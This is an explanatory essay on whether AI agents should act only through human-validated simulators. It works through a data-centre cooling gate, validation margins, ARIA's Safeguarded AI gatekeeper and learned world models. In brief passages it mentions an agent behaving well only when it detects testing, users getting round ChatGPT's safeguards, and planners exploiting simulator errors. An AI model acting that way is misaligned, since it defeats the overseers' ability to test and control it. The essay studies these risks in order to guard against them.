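# Should AI agents act only through human-validated simulators of their environment?

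## What it means for an agent to act through a simulator

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings. It takes in measurements or messages, chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. Engineers call the surroundings the environment, which can be a building, a chemistry laboratory or a customer's bank account. In each, some mistakes are expensive and a few are permanent. One proposal for making agents safer is to put a simulator between the agent and its environment. A simulator is a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. People would first test the simulator against reality and approve it. Every action the agent proposed would then run in the simulator, and only actions with an acceptable predicted outcome would go through to the real environment.

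Some critics of this proposal would let agents rely on world models they have learned from data. Others would use simulators but would not treat any simulator's results as final.

### An agent that cools a data centre

Cooling a data centre, a building full of servers, is a convenient example because companies have already given the job to agents of several designs. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at roughly 30 to 40 percent of a typical centre's energy use. Less cooling saves money, but too little overheats the servers. Suppose an agent sets the fan speed every five minutes. A simulator predicts the temperature of the warmest air that will enter any server over the next hour. This is the peak server inlet temperature, and its limit is 27 °C.

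That limit comes from engineering practice. In its slides, ASHRAE (2017), a technical society for heating and cooling engineers, identifies the air inlet as the place where temperature matters to the equipment. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) recommended 27 °C. It also named two operators that run hotter, at 29.4 °C and 35 °C, but advised a detailed engineering evaluation of the particular site before anyone follows them. Equipment can usually tolerate brief periods above the recommended range, but the example treats 27 °C as a hard limit. All the other numbers in the example are invented.

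Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the state of a data centre by sensor readings of the outside air, the supply air, the temperatures of the aisles between the racks, and the power the servers draw. An action is a new setting for the equipment. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network.

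A policy can work by reflex, such as speeding up the fans when an aisle gets hot. An agent that plans instead compares the predicted consequences of several possible actions before it chooses one. To do this it needs a world model, which is any model that predicts the effects of actions. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try things out there first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and many writers now use the term only for neural networks trained on video or sensor data. The broad sense is more useful here because it lets one compare a physicist's equations with a trained network that does the same job.

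### Written, twinned or learned

Meta's cooling simulator is the traditional kind. Engineers entered the building's geometry, construction materials, equipment efficiency and control strategies. Given the weather, the server load and a schedule of settings, the program uses differential equations to compute temperatures, pressures and energy use. Meta built it because trial and error on a live site is risky, since a single miscalculation could lead to a loss of power (Meta, 2022). An engineer who doubts a prediction from such a simulator can in principle find the assumption behind it.

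A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system that stays up to date using data from that system. If a filter clogs in the real building, the twin's airflow should change too. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires the twin's predictions to inform decisions about the physical system. It doesn't require people to write every equation by hand, and many twins are hybrids. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a twin of a real data centre that combines a standard building-energy simulator with a fast statistical model. They fitted the statistical model to the simulator's output and used it in adjusting the twin to match historical measurements. They mixed methods because detailed airflow simulation is accurate but often too slow for real-time control, and a simulator that has to approve an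 action must finish before the action is due.

A self-built world model is one that an agent learns from data. Zhan and colleagues used one in a commercial data centre. They argue that simulators of cooling systems are hard to calibrate and keep large errors even after calibration, so they trained a neural network on the operating logs to model how the server room responds, and derived a policy from it. Their system then ran the cooling units for a total of 2,000 hours, saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy and broke no safety constraint. They had also built a physical symmetry and the layout of the sensors and cooling units into the network, so even this model was not learned from data alone. In other agents, the world model may exist only implicitly, spread through the same network that picks the actions, with no separate component to test.

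A human-validated simulator is one that people have tested against reality and approved for a stated use. Learned and hand-written models can both pass or fail this validation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks world models on a scale that includes black-box learned simulators and models that experts have fully audited. The dispute is sharpest over models that an agent has learned and nobody has independently checked.

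### Training, planning and gating

The phrase "acting through a simulator" covers three different arrangements.

In training, the agent practises in the simulator, and the finished policy then acts in the real world. Meta's method starts from states recorded in its data centres. The agent tries many actions from each state, the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each action, and the policy learns from the best pairs of state and action. The agent can also practise under simulated weather and loads that the records do not contain. In a pilot that began in 2021, the trained policy set the supply airflow directly. Over the next couple of years, it cut fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification.

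In planning, the agent consults a model while it works. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google cooling system that took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted energy use and temperature for different combinations of actions, and the system picked the combination with the lowest predicted consumption that also met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The protection came from two lists of limits rather than from the learned models. The software checked each choice against a list the operators had written, and the local control system then checked it against a second list. Checking an action against a list takes less computation than simulating it, but the list can enforce only the limits that someone thought to include.

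A simulator gate runs each proposed action in a simulator and releases it only if the predicted outcome meets a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the cooling example, the specification is that the peak inlet temperature stays at or below 27 °C. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) presents a working simulator gate for laboratory robots, called VERID. Before any physical step, the controller must copy the current state of a digital twin of the workstation and execute the agent's block of commands on the copy. The simulation fast-forwards through incubation times and tracks materials, pipette tips, deck layout and time.

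Requiring agents to act *only* through human-validated simulators is a restriction on gating. An agent may not release an action until the approved simulator has cleared it. The requirement does not restrict how the agent was trained or how it plans. A developer could add a gate to the policy that Zhan and colleagues derived from operating logs without retraining it. Google's planner could keep planning with its own networks and submit each choice to a simulator that Google's engineers had approved. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not depend on how developers produced the AI system whose outputs it checks.

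Requiring an agent to train in a simulator is also separate from requiring it to simulate each action before taking it. Meta's policy learned with the help of an engineer-built simulator, then controlled the airflow without first simulating each setting. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, likewise argues that agents should do most of their learning and testing inside a world model and interact with the real world sparingly. That proposal restricts training and evaluation more than the release of individual actions. One could also restrict planning alone, by allowing an agent to look ahead only in a model that its overseers can read. Surveys of the field make part of this distinction. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), for example, separates models that replace the environment during training from models that evaluate a choice at decision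 time.

DCVerse combines training and gating, and it comes closest to the running example. Zhang and colleagues train a collection of policies in the twin. During operation, each policy proposes an action, the twin simulates it, and the system picks the best candidate and may show it to a human expert before release. The design differs from a strict gate in how it handles a predicted violation. Instead of refusing the action, the software moves it to the nearest one in a permitted set. A strict gate would simulate the altered action too, but the published algorithm has no step for this, although a formula elsewhere in the paper chooses among already corrected policies by simulating them.

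Refusing an action creates a problem, because a data centre still needs cooling while the agent looks for a better action, and leaving the fans as they are also has consequences. A gate therefore needs a fallback controller, which is simple and trusted and takes over when the main system cannot be relied on. At Google, the on-site rules that had previously run the plant served this purpose.

### How accurate is accurate enough

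Suppose the fans run at 70 percent of full speed and the agent proposes 55. The simulator predicts a peak inlet temperature of 26.4 °C, so the gate releases the action. If the real peak is 26.6 °C, the small prediction error doesn't matter. If it is 27.5 °C, the gate has produced a false clearance, meaning it released an action that failed in reality. The opposite error occurs when the simulator predicts 27.3 °C for an action that would really have peaked at 26.5 °C. The gate then blocks a harmless saving, and the electricity bill is higher than it needed to be.

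Fidelity is how closely a simulator's predictions match reality in the respects that matter for its use. For this gate, that means the peak inlet temperature. The program could misjudge pump power by 10 percent and still predict very well whether the inlet temperature will stay within the 27 °C limit. It could also predict the energy bill exactly and miss a hot corner behind one rack. After calibration, the DCVerse twin's average errors were 0.97 percent for return air temperature, 0.50 percent for the temperature of returning chilled water, and between 1.11 and 2.89 percent for cooling load and the various power readings. These errors are small, but the six quantities don't include server inlet temperature, to which the study applies its 27 °C limit, and a small average error is compatible with a large error at the peak. The study also reports that its policies met the limits 100 percent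 of the time while saving up to 4.09 percent of energy, but this result comes from runs in the twin, not in the building.

Validation means checking a simulator's predictions against reality for a stated use. The National Academies adopt a definition under which a model is judged "from the perspective of the intended uses", and they distinguish validation from code verification, which checks whether the program computes its model correctly. A cooling simulator can solve its equations perfectly even if they leave out a leaking door. In the example, engineers change the fan speed 200 times and compare the predicted peak temperature with the measured one each time. The two agree to within half a degree in 190 cases.

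Results like these can set a safety margin. If the true peak never exceeded the predicted peak by more than 0.5 °C, a gate that released only actions with a predicted peak of 26.5 °C or less would keep the true peak at or below 27 °C and prevent all false clearances. The true peak exceeded the prediction by more than 0.5 °C in ten of the 200 trials, so the margin can't guarantee this. It still reduces the risk, but it also makes the gate refuse some actions that would have stayed within the limit.

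Any such result holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Suppose that during all 200 trials the servers ran at between 30 and 80 percent of capacity and every fan worked. Those conditions are the simulator's domain of validity, where people have shown it to be accurate enough. If the owner installs new racks and the load climbs to 95 percent, the simulator will still output temperatures to one decimal place, but nobody has grounds to trust them. This limit also applies to digital twins, even though they update themselves. The National Academies warn that changes in the physical system, its sensors or the twin's own models may make it necessary to keep validating the twin for as long as it is in use.

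The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in a simulator and how it performs in the world. If the cooling agent stays within the limit for all of 1,000 simulated hours but breaks it in 12 of 1,000 hours in the building, those 12 hours are the gap. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, trace such gaps to idealised assumptions that omit seemingly minor factors such as friction, noise and sensor delays. An inaccurate simulator does not always produce a large gap, because a cautious agent may never go near the conditions where the predictions are wrong. An agent that tries to maximise savings is more likely to reach those conditions.

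### Three positions

Some hold that an agent should take no consequential action until that action has passed a trial run in a human-validated simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues defend a related, demanding view that replaces the trial run with a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Others, including Yang, hold that world models trained on real data can represent complicated environments better than hand-coded simulators do, and that agents should practise and plan in those learned models. A third group treats a simulated pass as evidence to weigh alongside field tests and monitoring. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) therefore want policy to set how much real-world validation a system needs, however well it performs in simulation.

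Much of the disagreement is about factual questions. How often does an agent that keeps the simulated servers cool also keep the real ones cool? When a planner searches thousands of settings for the cheapest one, does it tend to pick the very ones where the simulator is wrong? How far can engineers extend a domain of validity beyond the conditions they have tested? Can the people who sign off on a simulator tell when it has stopped matching the building? And what will an agent do if, after long practice in simulators, it mistakes the real data centre for another simulation?

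## The case for requiring a human-validated simulator

The case for the requirement begins with the limits of testing. Developers usually judge an AI system by trying it on many inputs and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can reveal faults but, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

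A long record of good behaviour supports a numerical estimate of risk, but only under certain assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. That conclusion is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Conditions can also change, for instance if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. And an agent that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

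Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict safety certification, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky AI to carry the same burden of proof. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. With that theory, an engineer can work out what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Advocates of validated simulators want to predict the effects of an agent's action just as well before the agent takes it.

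Some processes also happen too fast for a person to step in. *Safe-SDL* (2026) is a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. One of its examples is flash Joule heating, which heats a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so any human judgement about the plan has to come before the heating starts.

Data-centre operators have a more commercial reason to want AI decisions checked in advance. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. They attribute the decline to growing awareness that AI can introduce new kinds of failure and that its decisions are hard to follow. A simulated forecast lets operators inspect the predicted effects of a decision, such as a change in fan speed, before it is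 carried out.

### Why rules about outcomes need a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, and others can check that evidence.

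The most demanding kind of evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification. Without a proof, the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate the longer the computation runs. A trial run in a simulator gate is weaker evidence than a proof. The gate might simulate the cooling agent's next action under 1,000 combinations of weather and server load and find that the inlet air never exceeds 27 °C. A proof would cover every combination within a stated range, not just the 1,000 simulated. Either result could be wrong about the real building if the model of it is inaccurate.

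Software can enforce some rules without a model. If operators forbid fan speeds below 40 percent, for example, the software only has to check the agent's output. It can't check a rule that no server may take in air above 27 °C this way, because the agent doesn't output temperatures. Whether a fan speed of 55 percent breaks that rule depends on the weather, the load and the layout of the racks, and only a model can connect the speed to the temperature. Operators could avoid the model by setting a minimum fan speed that is safe on the worst day of the year, but the fans would then waste electricity the rest of the year.

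*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, proposes rules that compare outcomes, such as a limit on the probability that an AI system's action injures someone who would have been unhurt if the system had done nothing. To apply such a rule, a checker has to model what would happen with and without the action. A similar comparison would help the cooling gate when a chiller has failed and the inlet air will exceed 27 °C at any fan speed. A strict limit would block every action, including the best one, while a comparison with doing nothing would let the agent speed up the fans.

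A temperature limit is easy to write down, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot is much harder, since it would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the advice's effects. They also warn against measurable stand-ins for harm, which may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. The argument for requiring a human-validated simulator is therefore strongest where people can define in measurable terms what they want to avoid, as they can for most physical plant.

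### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers built it successfully. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scale to the cooling agent.

| Level | World model | Example for the cooling agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A policy trained directly on operating logs |
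| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts inlet temperatures by a process nobody can follow |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have written | A system that proposes many accounts of the airflow and rates the textbook account as plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have fully audited | Equations for air and heat, with stated uncertainties, that cooling engineers have checked in full |
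| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Simplified airflow equations with a proof that they never exclude anything the laws of physics allow |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never requests a fan speed above 100 percent, whatever the building does |

A model lower on the scale can be more accurate than one above it. For example, a black-box network at Level 1 may predict the temperature of a particular room better than audited equations at Level 3, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may sometimes have to choose between a model they can read and a model that predicts well. They place learned black boxes low because many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. With an audited model, an engineer can look for the assumption that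 fails in a new situation. Under the framework, the model should also represent the conditions under which each of its parts holds, so that people or software can check them while the system runs.

"Human-validated" can therefore mean two things. Suppose engineers compare a neural network's predictions with 200 measured outcomes and approve it for the conditions they tested. People have validated that simulator for a stated use, but it stays at Level 1 because nobody has examined how it arrives at its predictions. At Level 3, experts must understand and check the model itself. Anyone proposing the requirement has to choose between these meanings, because a black-box learned model can qualify only under the first.

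Neither reading requires people to write the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write it as a program whose parts people can read. They would place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it. They also allow one system to mix levels, so a data centre could use a rigorous model of its temperature sensors and a much rougher one of its customers.

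Customers, technicians and other people are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be about as capable as a person, and that nobody could expect to read it. They propose a world model that lists a set of things each person might do without assigning probabilities, an approach computer scientists call nondeterminism. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

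In the data centre, customers decide how hard the servers work. The model can predict a range for that use, such as 50 to 75 percent of capacity at three o'clock, instead of an exact figure, and the gate can then require the fans to cope with the whole range. A range of 10 to 100 percent would make the gate so cautious that it blocked nearly every saving. If the range stops at 75 percent and a customer pushes the servers to 85, the gate may allow an action that overheats them. The engineers therefore still have to know the limits of what customers will do. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same method in their reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model, since a model can represent its own uncertainty.

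### One cooling action through the gate

Suppose that at two in the afternoon the fans are running at 70 percent of full speed, the servers are at 60 percent of capacity, and the warmest air entering any server is at 25.2 °C. The gate first copies the sensor readings into the simulator, because a forecast has to start from the building's actual state.

A mistake at this stage spoils the later steps. *Safe-SDL* describes a case from autonomous chemistry in which a synthesis made an unwanted by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so standard mass spectrometry did not at first tell them apart. The system treated the synthesis as successful, went on to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. A simulator that started from the same incorrect description of the flask's contents would have approved those reactions.

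Readings can also be out of date. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a design for software that distributes computing jobs among data centres. If the reading for a slow-changing quantity such as outside temperature is stale, the software substitutes a forecast and widens the uncertainty. For a safety-critical quantity such as spare power capacity, it substitutes a pessimistic value, for example the lowest of the past hour. If no substitute is safe, it waits for fresh data.

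The gate must also stop the state from changing between the check and the action. In *Safe-SDL*, the controller locks the equipment it is about to use so that no other process can alter it. Without such a lock in the data centre, a job scheduler might move a heavy load onto the racks a minute after the gate had approved slower fans.

The agent now proposes to cut the fans from 70 to 55 percent. The gate simulates the next hour at this setting for every permitted level of server use, from 50 to 75 percent. At 60 percent, the most likely level, the predicted peak is 26.4 °C, which would pass if the gate checked only that case. At 75 percent the predicted peak is 27.2 °C, or 27.7 °C with the half-degree safety margin based on the engineers' validation trials.

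That is above the limit, so the gate rejects the action and reports the load at which it failed. The agent tries 64 percent. The worst predicted peak is now 26.4 °C, or 26.9 °C with the margin, and the gate releases the action. The gate compares the limit with the highest temperature predicted at any moment of the hour. *Safe-SDL* likewise tests the whole path from the present state to the target, because a process can end in a safe state after passing through an unsafe one.

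An agent has limited time to find an acceptable plan and may need several attempts. In Cruzes's design, each failed check adds a constraint that rules out the rejected plan, and the optimiser solves the problem again. If no plan passes before the control cycle ends, the system keeps the current arrangement and alerts an operator. Zhang and colleagues include an optional expert review, in which an engineer can approve the action, change it or substitute a conservative policy. At one action every five minutes, reviewing them all would mean 288 decisions a day.

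Once the fans slow down, the gate also checks whether the building behaves as predicted. Dalrymple asks for monitoring that compares incoming data with the model, and especially with the assumptions behind the safety argument. Suppose that ten minutes after release, the simulator uses the measured load to predict a temperature of 25.7 °C for the warmest inlet air, but the sensor reads 26.5 °C. No server has passed the 27 °C limit, but the 0.8 °C difference is larger than the margin the engineers allowed, which suggests a change that the simulator leaves out, such as a broken fan. The monitor should act on the mismatch without waiting for the air to reach the limit. It would miss a hot corner that has no sensor.

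The fallback controller then takes over and runs the fans at 90 percent until engineers find the cause. Dalrymple describes a backup policy of this kind, which gives up some performance for stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. The fallback controller should not depend on the simulator that was just wrong.

The fallback also needs enough time to work. If the inlet air can warm by one degree in two minutes and faster fans take three minutes to have an effect, a monitor that trips at 26.5 °C trips too late. *Safe-SDL* handles this with a control barrier function, a technique from control theory. The function defines a safe region where, from every state, at least one available control will keep the system inside. The cooling gate would therefore refuse an action, even one with an acceptable forecast, if the fallback could not then recover from an unexpected change.

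### Which designs have faced a real test

VERID, the laboratory system presented in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, has run on a physical liquid-handling robot. The researchers used dyes and water, which are cheap and easy to measure. In one trial, the agent tried to lower all eight of the robot's pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent then used seven tips for mixing and four at a time for sampling. Without the check, the robot could have driven a tip into the wall of the trough.

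Another trial produced a false clearance. The agent had to dilute four dyes in steps, halving the concentration each time. Its commands passed the gate and the robot carried them out, but for three of the dyes each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The pipette had been working at the bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so about 70 percent of the dye was carried over at each step instead of half. Some tips had also pressed flat against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them.

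VERID's simulator does not model how liquids flow, so it could not have predicted the problem. The agent noticed the bad results and suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the full cause by watching video of the wells. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99. One catch and one miss are too few to give a rate of false clearances, but both fit the pattern that the gate catches errors only in what the simulator models.

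VERID also shows how a digital twin can help a system recover when stopping halfway would be wasteful. A communication failure interrupted one experiment while the robot was working on the fourth dye. The digital twin still had a record of every well, so the system could continue from that point without repeating the first three dyes.

*PRISM* (2026) describes another laboratory system with a physical trial. The system turns a user's request into robot instructions, refines them through repeated simulation in Omniverse, a 3D simulation platform, and then executes them. The researchers ran the full process on a standard procedure for measuring DNA. The simulator helps prepare a whole protocol in advance, so PRISM resembles the gate in the cooling example less than VERID does.

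*Safe-SDL* has the most complete design for a laboratory gate but the least evidence. A request passes through simulation and testing before execution, and the controller aborts if the observed behaviour departs significantly from the prediction. In the paper's main illustration, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst to a reactor all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the gate blocks the plan, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but identifies neither the reaction nor the laboratory, and it leaves deployment results to future versions. It does propose useful measures, including the share of safe operations that a gate wrongly blocks.

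*Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a system that strictly checks commands but does not have people validate the simulator behind those checks. One AI agent builds a digital twin of the laboratory from design files and camera images, then tests workflows in it. A second agent uses the twin to generate safety rules that every physical command must pass. Feedback from the equipment helps calibrate the twin, but an agent's calibration of its own twin is not human validation. To meet the requirement, people would still have to test the finished twin against the laboratory and approve it.

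The data-centre designs have been tried less in the physical world. In Cruzes's design, the twin has to approve every plan because the optimiser that produces the plans uses a simplified, linear description of the system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement and lists some of what such a description omits, including brief temperature swings, limits on how fast power can rise and the time coolant takes to settle. Moving a large job to another site can overload a cooling circuit there and slow a whole rack of servers, even when the plan satisfies the optimiser's equations.

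Cruzes tested the optimiser. On problems with eight sites and 20 classes of job, it usually found the best plan in about a tenth of a second and never took longer than a minute, well within the five-minute control cycle. Those times exclude the simulation that must follow. Cruzes also compared methods of placing jobs in three imagined regions and describes the results as qualitative. None of the three comparisons examines whether the twin would catch a dangerous plan.

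Zhang and colleagues, whose cooling results came from runs in a digital twin, support their design with a mathematical argument that a policy's performance in the twin approaches its performance in the building as the twin approaches an exact copy. For imperfect twins, the bound depends on the twin's largest error for any action in any state. The argument shows why accuracy matters, but the average errors they report can't establish that the twin is accurate enough for the guarantee to be useful.

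*LC-Opt* (2025) validates a digital twin of a liquid-cooling system against the behaviour of the one that cools Frontier, an American supercomputer, and sets out how a team might move from simulation to live control. The next planned step is a small physical test rig. After that, an agent would run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it would receive live data and compute decisions, but the software would only record them and compare them with the existing controller's. Finally, the agent would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Under this plan, an agent that succeeds in the simulator would still go through further tests before controlling any part of a working data centre.

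### The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto

Equipment makers and software firms have begun to promote the gate as good practice. In February 2026 the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body with more than 200 members, published an "Industrial AI Agent Manifesto". *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, presents the manifesto as ten laws for agents in places such as hospitals, factories and power grids. The law closest to the gate requires a validation layer separating the agent that proposes an action from the machinery that executes it. Another requires an emergency stop, human override and "graceful degradation to simpler control modes". Halting an agent abruptly can leave a physical system in an unsafe state, which is also why the other designs include a fallback controller.

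The manifesto requires less than a simulator gate in one respect, because its digital twin could do the required checks without simulating what happens next. The twin checks the present state of the plant, the constraints in force and the rules of the field when an agent consults it. It could refuse a drug dose above the permitted maximum, for instance, without predicting how the patient would respond. None of the ten laws specifies how accurate the twin must be or how people should test it against reality, although the rest of the manifesto depends on both.

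Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley say that the approach already works in production. They name the industries where Consortium members use digital twins, but they do not identify a site where a twin vetoes an AI agent's actions, and they give no failure rates. The lead author, Pieter van Schalkwyk, works for XMPro, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and he and Whiteley advise agent developers to consider partnerships with sellers of digital twins. According to a note at the end, the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the Consortium's. The manifesto is weak evidence that the method prevents accidents, though it is useful for learning what some suppliers want customers to demand.

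### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

The most ambitious attempt to put the idea into practice came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with Dalrymple's document, first published in February 2024. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of another agent's actions well enough to keep that agent within agreed limits.

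Advanced AI would do most of the work of building the gatekeeper. It would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify what counts as safe. It would then search for a proof that the agent's risk stays below a stated level, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof. Teams of people would audit the world model, because every later guarantee depends on it. Dalrymple called such audited models the "root of trust". The plan had one branch for tools, one for machine learning and one for applications such as electricity grids and supply chains.

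The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple reasoned that governments and companies race to deploy AI partly because they see no safe, profitable alternative. He wanted to convince them that systems with quantitative guarantees could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years, and could capture more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation then becomes a rational choice for each player. For this to work, the programme needed both a successful demonstration and agreement among scientists around the world that the route was feasible.

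The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, says that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop the specialised machine learning the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the same abilities, and that the selection would probably end without a winner. ARIA cancelled the selection and decided to expand the work on tools. The interview also says that conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

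ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems under computer control and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The call would have supported demonstrations of AI working in such systems with quantitative safety guarantees, as a less risky way to deploy AI than a general chat service. ARIA said that rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Existing projects in the first phase could run to their scheduled end.

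Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director when he became technical adviser, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that £18 million once set aside for machine learning had moved to tools, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme still pursues the technical idea on a smaller scale. Applications still in scope include systems with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour carries a certificate of safety.

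None of these reasons shows that gatekeepers fail. ARIA did not report that a gate had released dangerous actions, or that experts had tried to model a power grid and found it impossible. If general-purpose models can now do more of the modelling and proving, a gatekeeper may have become easier to build. The setback is to the political aim, because a gate protects people only from agents whose owners install it, and wide agreement to do so now looks further away. But the programme can't count as evidence that the idea works, because ARIA cancelled the call meant to demonstrate it in physical systems.

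By November 2026 the programme had a total budget of £59 million. Its newest awards provide £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct. One stated aim is to contain AI agents, so some of this work could support a gate. Software is also easier to verify than a building, because a program's behaviour follows largely from its code, while a building's also depends on doors, filters and weather. HASH, a start-up that studies the supply of medicines, is continuing a smaller effort on physical systems. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems for them.

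## The case for letting agents learn their own world models

HASH's models of medicine supply took a lot of work and cover one part of one industry. Researchers who favour learned world models doubt that people can build models by hand for most of the environments where agents will act. They would instead train a model on records of what followed past actions, and improve it as new records come in.

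In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Yang argues for letting agents learn their own world models. The argument starts from how slow or risky practice can be. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, has produced superhuman Go players and gold-medal performances in programming contests. Trials in both are quick and safe. But a robot can try an action only as fast as its arm moves, an agent that trains machine-learning models may wait days for one result, and a scientific experiment can take months. Other trials are quick but risky, such as practising on someone's live bank account.

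Slow results also make learning unstable. While one copy of the agent waits for an outcome, the training software keeps updating the policy with results from other copies, so the outcome belongs to an outdated policy by the time it arrives. The usual correction weights the old result by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the same action. If each update makes a rare action 10 percent more likely, the weight after 50 updates is about 117, and a single old result can outweigh the rest. Standard algorithms cap these weights, but if nearly every weight reaches the cap, the agent learns almost nothing.

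Hand-coded simulators would make practice cheap, but Yang calls them brittle. In robotics, their images differ from real camera images and their physics differs from real physics. In science, they leave out complications that occur in the laboratory. They also cover too little. Practice environments for agents that operate computers often lack the detail of consumer software, and their tasks may not resemble what people do all day. Early simulated customers followed scripts, while a language model can play a customer who is vague, changes the subject or gets angry.

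The world model in this proposal has three learned parts. One predicts what an action will do, another predicts how well the result serves the task, and the third generates realistic tasks to practise on. For the cooling agent, these would be a forecast of temperatures, a score for energy use and overheating, and a believable mix of weather and server loads. Yang would add a prediction of how much time or computing power each action takes, so that an agent can try less demanding options first.

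Data from the agent's occasional real actions should then correct the world model as well as the agent. The idea extends Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 algorithm. If the model predicts a peak of 26.4 °C and the sensors read 27.5 °C, training adjusts the model, and all later practice uses a better forecast. A digital twin built only from fixed equations can adjust its parameters in response to the same error, but it can't add an effect that the equations leave out.

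That advantage makes the model harder to approve, because engineers who tested it on Monday have not tested the version that exists on Friday. A developer could let one copy keep learning and submit it for testing every few months, while the gate went on using the last approved version. This is compatible with Yang's own standards, which include continual calibration against real logs and human evaluation, and under which an agent's performance in the real world is the best test of the model it trained in. The paper argues against relying on hand-written simulators but gives little reason to skip validation.

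### LeCun's planner and its guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with those who would require human-validated simulators that an agent should predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He told an audience at Brown University that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But he wants the agent to make the predictions with a model it has learned.

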